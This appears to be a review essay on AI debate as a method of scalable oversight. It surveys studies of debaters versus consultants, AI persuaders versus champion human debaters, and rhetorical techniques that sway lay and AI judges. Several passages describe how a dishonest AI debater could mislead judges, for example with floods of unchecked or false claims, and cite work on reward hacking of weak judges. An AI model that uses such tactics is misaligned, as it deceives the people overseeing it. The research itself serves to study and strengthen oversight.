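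This is a difficulty for the theory of AI debate, which depends on one debater refuting the other's lies. It also fits badly with the New York transcripts, where some judges erred because they ended the debate before anyone could reply. The results may differ because experienced human debaters are better at refuting arguments than a small language model from 2024, whose replies often only accused the other side of misinterpretation. No study has compared the two directly.

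An opponent may also be useful in training even if the judge learns little from the replies. By the end of training, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words than at the start. The consultants quoted about 70% less, though this drop was barely significant, and 98% of the quotations in their second speeches were repeated from their first. A consultant can do this without being penalized because nobody is presenting better evidence for the other answer.

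### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Hiding the story from the judge is a convenient way to make the debaters experts, but their only advantage is then that they can read it. When an AI system is better than its supervisor at mathematics or programming, that advantage will not come from a text the supervisor can't read. Research since 2024 has concentrated on tasks in which the judge can see the whole problem but finds it hard.

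Researchers have also questioned consultancy as a standard of comparison. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people supervise AI advice, cites criticism of consultancies in which the expert has to defend an assigned answer. Elasky and colleagues object that a consultant who must argue for something it wouldn't endorse gives the judge artificially bad advice, so almost any alternative would look good by comparison. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) defends the comparison by observing that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is already in a consultancy. But most chatbots don't defend a wrong answer half the time. We therefore can't use the ten-point gap in the New York study to estimate how much a chatbot's users would gain from hearing a second chatbot.

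Elasky and colleagues used a fairer comparison. They compared debates between a solver and a critic that was free to agree with consultancies in which the solver defended its own solution alone. A weaker model judged both. The problems were 976 programming tasks, where the researchers could check solutions by running the code, and 120 visual puzzles from the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2.

The study tested five pairs of models and scored the judges with a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so that a judge can't do well by approving everything. Debate improved the score significantly in three pairs. The score rose by 15.7 points when Claude Opus 4.5 judged the newer Opus 4.6, and by 14.0 when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro. A pair of Qwen models gained 14.0 points, or 7.3 with simpler instructions. The other two pairs, both of smaller open models, showed no effect.

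Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input that made the program fail. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the judges checked the solutions less often when there was a critic, and treated its disagreement as one more opinion to summarise. Because they had only five pairs, the researchers regard their explanation as a well-supported hypothesis.

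These judges were AI models, but debate has also helped people on scientific questions with no hidden text, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

These judges can confirm a counterexample in a program without trusting whoever supplied it, much as the judges in New York could with a certified quotation. This may be why debate can work without a hidden text when the task is code. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether it would work as well for creative writing or designing experiments, where a judge can't run such a test.

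Competition may not be the best way to use two experts, even on questions with known answers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a protocol in which two advisers work together to resolve their disagreement. The advisers were pairs of strong models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the judges were weaker models that would have done worse on their own. The collaborative protocol gave more accurate verdicts than debate in 10 of 12 conditions. However, cooperation works only if both advisers are trying to find the right answer, and Irving and colleagues designed debate for cases where nobody can assume that.

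## Debate champions against AI persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked 56 elite debaters to change people's opinions about UK policy in one-to-one text conversations, and set AI systems the same task. Unlike the student debaters in New York, who could quote from a story their opponents had also read, these debaters had no story to quote from and no opponent.

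All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions, 11 were continental champions, and on average they had competed for almost nine years. They voted for the ten positions they expected to argue most persuasively, which included keeping the monarchy, allowing more immigrants and raising the state pension age. They had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research each, and practised on about five real people. The four most persuasive won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, averaging about £8.50, that depended on how well they did relative to the AI.

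The people whom the human and AI persuaders tried to persuade rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Software randomly assigned each person to a human or an AI, and nobody told them which. The typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The researchers measured every persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

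| Persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Selected members of the public | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI systems therefore shifted opinion by about 12.9 points. The debaters did better than any other group of people in the table, but they were only 1.1 points ahead of the selected members of the public, who did no paid research, and the margins of error overlap. The selected members of the public were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers who had competed in a three-week persuasion contest.

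This is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that tournaments teach debaters to overpower ordinary listeners. But the debaters had trained to speak in front of judges, so they may not have performed their best when typing to a stranger.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Forty-three of the debaters came back for a second study, which began with two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, see how far each one had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point.

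After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance. In an analysis that pooled both studies, the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 afterwards. (The lead of 4.6 points comes from the first study alone.) Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's persuasiveness. The best was a coached debater, who was still 4.0 points behind the AI.

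Limiting the AI's speed and length made much more difference. In the first study, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and began to appear in less than a second. In the second study, the researchers held one version of the AI to about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way.

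The slowed AI's one remaining advantage was that it sent more messages. Its conversations averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters. The rules may also have slowed the debaters. To keep out AI-generated text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, so debaters couldn't paste in answers they had prepared during the eight hours of research. Debaters also couldn't type while waiting for a reply.

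Unlike a fast-talking policy debater, the AI gained from sheer quantity even though nobody was trying to answer it.

### Claims that listeners could not check

Hackenburg and colleagues used software to pick out the factual claims in every persuader's messages and check them by searching the web. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The coached debaters made between four and five.

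Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. This suggests that false claims also helped persuade people, since leaving them out should otherwise have improved the prediction. Listeners could barely tell when a partner's claims were false (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 would mean they couldn't tell at all).

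These listeners seem to have rewarded information whether or not it was true, which is what a dishonest AI debater would hope for.

It is less certain that the number of claims caused the persuasion. The percentages describe differences between group averages, and the groups differed in other ways. Slowing the AI changed the length, speed and content of its messages at once. The 37 claims also partly reflect the AI's instructions. The researchers had told it to persuade people by giving them information, because earlier research had found this to be the most effective strategy.

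The debaters' results also don't fully fit the explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make 50% more claims but did not clearly make them more persuasive. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the debaters but only tied with them. The debaters may have chosen better arguments or explained them better, which a count of claims would not measure.

There is separate evidence that telling an AI to concentrate on facts makes it less accurate. Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, a Bulgarian summary of a Bloomberg column, describes an earlier experiment with 19 language models and nearly 80,000 people. Models told to concentrate on facts and information made about 25 claims in ten minutes, and the accuracy of one OpenAI model fell from 78% to 62%. At 62%, a conversation with 25 claims would contain nine or ten false ones.

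The column compares this to the "Gish gallop", a debating tactic named after the creationist Duane Gish, in which a speaker makes so many claims so quickly that the listener can't sort the true ones from the false. The comparison is fair in describing the effect, but the models in the champions study varied widely in accuracy. Some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. An AI can make many claims without making false ones, but listeners gave it little reason to avoid false claims.

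### Contests in which the AI had an opponent

IBM began work on Project Debater, an AI system, in 2012, and in February 2019 it debated Harish Natarajan, a former European champion, on stage about whether to subsidise preschools. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes the format as a simplified version of parliamentary debate, with 15 minutes of preparation and three short speeches each. The audience voted before and after, and whoever gained more votes won. Natarajan won, as support for his side rose from 13% to 30% while support for the machine's side fell from 79% to 62%. The scoring favoured him because 79% of the audience already agreed with the machine, which left it only 21% to win over.

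*Gradual disempowerment from AI in competitive debating*, an essay by a former debater and judge, reports that 58% of the same audience said the losing machine had given them the more enriching content, while 20% said Natarajan had. According to the essay, Natarajan offered fewer facts but framed them better and tied them more directly to the motion. In the 2026 study, information and persuasion went together. When the researchers slowed the AI, people's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong its arguments were both fell by about 12 points. The two results may differ because today's models are much better at fitting facts into an argument, or because Natarajan was there to explain why the machine's facts mattered less than they seemed to.

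More recent systems have done better against opponents. Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) built DeepDebater, which can argue a complete policy debate round. In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, they report that expert coaches preferred its arguments and evidence.

In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) set Meta's Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced debaters in 100 written debates of six turns each. Five people rated each debate without knowing who had written what. The model won 51.2% of the time and came sixth out of 21 on average score. It generally scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but no higher on most matters of substance, such as evidence and originality.

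The two 2026 studies don't show that an opponent cancels the AI's advantage, even though the AI was clearly ahead without one and roughly level with one. Llama 3.1 is older and weaker than most of the models in the champions study, and the raters scored a debate they had read, while the people in the champions study took part in the conversation. Belluzzo and colleagues also found that raters' own opinions tended to move towards whichever side they thought had won, whether a human or the model had argued it. The raters scored how well each side argued, so this result can't show whether their opinions moved towards the truth.

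### What an equal opponent might change

Each participant in the champions study heard from one persuader and no opponent, so their role was closer to a judge's in consultancy than in debate. The persuaders also all argued the same side of each topic. For example, both the debaters and the AI systems argued for keeping the monarchy.

These positions have no answer key either, so a shift of 12.9 points isn't necessarily a mistake. Somebody who knew little about the state pension may have been right to move after learning several true things about it. The study measures how far an AI can shift people's opinions, and an AI debater may sway a judge just as much. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who started with less knowledge of the issue (7.0 points versus 5.4), and the judge in AI debate is supposed to know less than the debaters.

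Unlike these listeners, a judge would know that both speakers want to win, which could matter a good deal. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment, with 1,500 conversations or participants' responses analysed by issue, in which telling people they were talking to an AI barely changed how far it persuaded them. Telling them that it intended to persuade them reduced its persuasive effect by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale and made them see it as colder and more manipulative.

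A judge who discounts every claim by the same amount is harder to mislead but also harder to inform, because suspicion alone doesn't help the judge tell true from false. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* gives its AI judge of consultancies more selective instructions, warning that the consultant may lie and telling the judge to trust only the quotations that the software has verified. In a conversation about immigration, the listener has no equivalent of these verified quotations to trust.

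Suppose two copies of the AI argue opposite sides, and each could move a judge by 13 points on its own. If their effects cancel, the judge ends up where she began, however persuasive they are. The verdict then depends on whether arguing for the correct answer makes one copy slightly more persuasive than the other, as it did in Khan and colleagues' debates about short stories.

An opponent could turn a large number of claims into a weakness. Nine or ten of the 25 claims in that conversation were false, and under the rule that Irving and colleagues proposed, the opponent would need to expose only one of them to win. But the judge has to recognise that the opponent is right. If one AI says that a benefit would cost £2 billion a year and the other says £4 billion, a judge who couldn't spot a false number in a conversation with one AI now has to choose between two numbers. To settle the dispute,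 the judge would need evidence that neither debater could alter, such as official statistics.

Two debaters at full speed would also give the judge about 74 claims to consider instead of 37. Holding the AI to human speed and length removed about 30% of its effect on opinion, which suggests length limits as a remedy, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether people who read fewer claims are better at noticing the false ones.

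When the researchers surveyed the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations with debaters, much of the change in opinion had faded, whether a human or an AI had produced it. This would be some comfort in an election campaign, but it wouldn't help in AI debate, where the judge's verdict becomes a training signal as soon as the debate ends.

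## Lay judges where the answer is known

The people who discussed the monarchy with debate champions heard only one side, and nobody could mark their final opinions right or wrong. In two studies from October 2026, ordinary people heard two opposing speakers on a question with a known answer. In one study, rhetorical technique moved verdicts towards whichever side used it. In the other, debate made people more accurate, although many were still wrong at the end.

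### Detective puzzles

For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, researchers at Brown University had AI models debate who was guilty in four short mystery stories. One debater accused the real culprit, while the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original puzzle had found most suspicious. In "The Diamond Necklace", for example, a necklace disappears from a wealthy hostess's bed during a party. The culprit is a guest whose pointed heels leave marks in thick carpet, and the innocent suspect is a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets.

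The researchers modelled the debates on Lincoln-Douglas and on Public Forum, another American school format. Each side gave three short speeches: one set out the facts, one made the accusation and one answered the other side. Rebuttals could reinterpret earlier evidence but could not add any. An AI model then scored both sides with a rubric adapted from Public Forum, and the researchers regenerated any debate in which either side scored below 27 out of 30. In every debate they kept, the case for the wrong suspect had therefore earned an excellent score by tournament standards.

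Each story had one plain debate. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to add one of four techniques: anchoring the judge on the facts given first, extra length, technical-sounding jargon, or logical fallacies. They made two versions for each technique on each side, which, with the plain debate, gave 17 debates per story and 68 in all. Both debaters drew on the same story evidence in every debate.

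The analysis covered 369 people, who each read one debate and chose a suspect. They didn't see the story itself, and they earned a 50-cent bonus for choosing the culprit.

| Who used a technique | Judges | Chose the first speaker's suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

The estimated effect of a technique is 8.6 percentage points, half the difference between the last two rows. Chance would rarely produce an effect this large (p = 0.002), but the true effect could plausibly be from 3 to 14 points. It may also depend on who uses the technique. First speakers did no better with one than without, while second speakers gained about 21 points, but only 72 people read the plain debates, so this difference could be due to chance.

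In the plain debates, judges chose the culprit about 51% of the time, roughly what chance would produce. The researchers didn't test whether technique helped the true side more than the false one, but their figures imply that it helped both about equally. Judges were correct about 60% of the time when the technique supported the case against the culprit, and about 43% of the time when it supported the case against the innocent suspect.

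These debates gave the truth no advantage for technique to overturn. The researchers had picked a tempting wrong suspect, and judges had no certified quotations to rely on. No comparison group read only the story or heard only one accuser, so the study can't show whether debate made judges better or worse.

### How far to trust the 8.6 points

The researchers selected debates in which the techniques were likely to work. Six AI models judged every debate, and the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if at least one model switched to the side using the technique and none switched away from that side. They regenerated the rest. An average attempt at jargon or fallacy would probably have swayed people less.

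Rhetorical techniques can even backfire when nobody has selected them this way. In *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen (2026) showed true and false claims about the climate to 5,121 people in five European countries. Each person read eight claims, five of which used a technique such as name-calling or loaded language. Overall, the techniques made people agree less, mainly with the true claims.

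However, an AI debater in training would also keep only what works. The filter at Brown was a mild version of that process, and it suggests a debater could find ways to influence people by practising on AI judges.

No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but each came from only about 75 judges. The longer speeches also contained another supporting reason, so some of their effect may have come from judges sensibly giving weight to that reason.

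Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that accuser spoke second. The researchers interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker, which would be the reverse of the pattern at the Hobart and William Smith round robin. But the culprit's accuser always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the results would look the same if the first two stories were easier. The researchers would have needed to swap the order within each story to tell whether speaking order or story difficulty caused the gap.

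People who had judged debates or taken part in them were no more accurate than the rest, and people who knew about a particular technique went along with it as often as people who didn't.

### The missing reply

When the researchers added a technique to one side, they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so if a speaker claimed that only two explanations were possible, the opponent couldn't point out a third. Even in the plain debates, the models wrote their rebuttals to a planned summary of the opposing case, without seeing the opponent's actual words.

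The 2018 proposal relies on the other debater to expose a misleading argument. In the prime-counting game, Bob wins because he sees Alice's count for each half before choosing which to challenge. If he had to write his challenge beforehand, she could put the extra prime in the half he didn't challenge. The detective study measures how much a technique sways judges when nobody responds, and an opponent who could respond might have reduced the effect.

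Some evidence suggests that pointing out a technique helps. Among people who read a debate with a technique in it, the 30% who correctly identified the side using it chose that side 48% of the time, while the rest chose it 63% of the time. *A technocognitive approach to detecting fallacies in climate misinformation* (2024) summarises experiments in which explaining a misleading technique worked whether people read the explanation before or after the misinformation. Factual corrections failed when people read them before the misinformation.

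But the judges who correctly identified which side had used the technique were no better at choosing the culprit. The technique was used to argue for the real culprit in about half of the debates, so distrusting it misled judges about as often as it helped them. Suspicion was also a poor guide to whether a technique had been used, since 49% of the people who read a plain debate thought they had noticed biased arguing, compared with 55% of those who read a debate with a technique. A useful reply would have to show what was wrong with the argument rather than just accuse the speaker of using a trick.

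The evidence on how much replies help is mixed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that the model learned to exploit an even weaker judge sooner, but that an additional round of debate made up for this. In the training experiment on short stories, replies added at most two points to the judge's accuracy.

The Brown judges couldn't ask questions either. This probably matters less, since Khan and colleagues found that asking questions made no difference to human judges' accuracy.

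### Scientific discoveries

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the debates were about ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, mirror molecules and images of black holes. The researchers wrote ten pairs of statements on each development, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair was about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable.

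Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words a turn. In the debate about airliners, one copy pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers from 1976. The other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

The five experiments with people had 507 participants, who agreed not to look anything up. Each chose a statement, read the arguments and then chose again. In one experiment, the second choice was about a different claim on the same topic. Two other experiments continued with a group discussion.

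| What people read | Right before | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A single expert (consultancy) | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, followed by a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| A debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant by itself (p = 0.028), and it probably exaggerates the benefit because that group happened to start well below 50%, while every other group started at about 50%.

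Three of the experiments asked people the same question immediately before and after a debate, and combining their results gives a smaller but more reliable estimate. Accuracy across the 324 participants rose from 48% to 59%. After the debate, 58 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 25 switched the other way, an imbalance that would rarely occur by chance.

A single expert changed a larger share of minds than a debate did, but didn't make people more accurate. Of the 80 people in the consultancy experiment, 16 moved to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Their average confidence nevertheless rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, a larger increase than after debate. The contrast suggests that hearing an opponent helped people judge, but the groups' final accuracy differed by only about nine points, which could be chance with so few people in the consultancy group.

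In the main debate experiment, people who started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had ever built a supersonic airliner, improved most. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, while people who started with the true belief went from 62% to 70%. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the sceptical judges improved least. That study used claims about COVID-19, on which people had strong views, whereas few people have strong views on topics from the main experiment such as mirror molecules. Debate may correct false beliefs more easily when people don't hold them strongly. People who start at 20% also have more room to improve, which may explain part of the difference.

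### Whether several judges would help

The researchers also tried counting votes. They grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took the majority's answer, which was right 62.5% of the time. This is about what we would expect if people made their mistakes independently. If each of three judges has a probability *p* of being right, the majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

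For *p* = 0.59, this comes to 63%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other before their final choice didn't help. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence continued to rise.

Majority voting would have lowered accuracy on "The Missing Briefcase", the hardest of the four detective stories. Only 29% of the people who explained their choice had chosen the culprit, and at that rate a majority of three would be right about 20% of the time.

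The judges' explanations for "The Diamond Necklace" show that a particular piece of evidence can matter. Of the 34 people who relied mainly on physical evidence, such as the heel marks, 29 chose the culprit. Only four of the other 16 did, and many of those 16 thought the colonel's large pockets gave him the best opportunity. One reader mentioned the marks in the carpet but found the pockets more persuasive. In that debate, the colonel's accuser had the longer speeches. The culprit's accuser had presented the decisive clue, but the judge still had to recognize its importance.

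### AI judges on the same questions

AI judges benefited less than people did. When the models had no instructions about what to believe, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly.

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The larger models in the table could probably have answered most of the questions without a debate, so debate could help them little. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, was initially more accurate than a coin toss, but debate removed that entire advantage. Since it could already answer many of the questions correctly, the debater arguing for the false answer must often have persuaded it to switch.

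The researchers instructed AI judges to hold a true or false belief about each topic, so that some started out wrong. Debate then improved overall accuracy by 7 points for GPT-4o and 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to move slightly further towards whatever it had been told to believe. A model that holds on to an assigned belief may be following instructions, so this is weak evidence about how it would treat a belief of its own.

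When a panel of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, judges in the minority were also more likely to give up a right answer (16.5%) than a wrong one (8.6%). In panels that mixed different models and personas, minority judges gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. Developers who want a second opinion from an AI judge should therefore not ask another copy of the same model.

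### How much technique can change

The strong form of the pessimistic argument, that technique decides debates whichever side is right, doesn't fit the results on scientific discoveries, where the two debaters were equally skilled and the true side still gained support. It fits the New York debates even less well. The weaker claim that technique can move a verdict by several points regardless of the truth still stands.

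How much that matters depends on how large an advantage the truth already has. In the Brown researchers' statistical model, a technique multiplies the odds that a judge will choose the side using it by 1.44. Suppose it had the same effect in other debates, and only the false side used it. Accuracy of 59%, as in the debates about discoveries, means odds of about 1.44 to 1 in favour of the truth. The technique would cancel that advantage and reduce accuracy to 50%. Accuracy of 84%, as in New York, means odds of 5.25 to 1, and the technique would reduce accuracy only to 78%.

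The calculation is only an illustration, since nobody has added these techniques to the other debates, but it suggests why the two October studies are compatible. An influence too small to change most verdicts when judges have good evidence can decide the result when they are nearly guessing. Reliable quotations and a chance to reply may therefore protect judges from these techniques even if they never learn to notice them.

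If a technique helps the true and false sides equally, as the techniques in the detective study appeared to, its effects should roughly cancel out in self-play, where both debaters can learn it. The Brown researchers never gave both sides a technique in the same debate, so this remains untested.

Techniques that help false claims more than true ones would be a greater danger, because their effects wouldn't cancel out between equally skilled debaters. Bruns and colleagues found two possible examples, appeals to authority and false choices between two options, which increased agreement with false claims about the climate relative to true ones. Their readers had no opponent to question the authority or point out a third option, and nobody has yet measured how much of the effect would remain with one.
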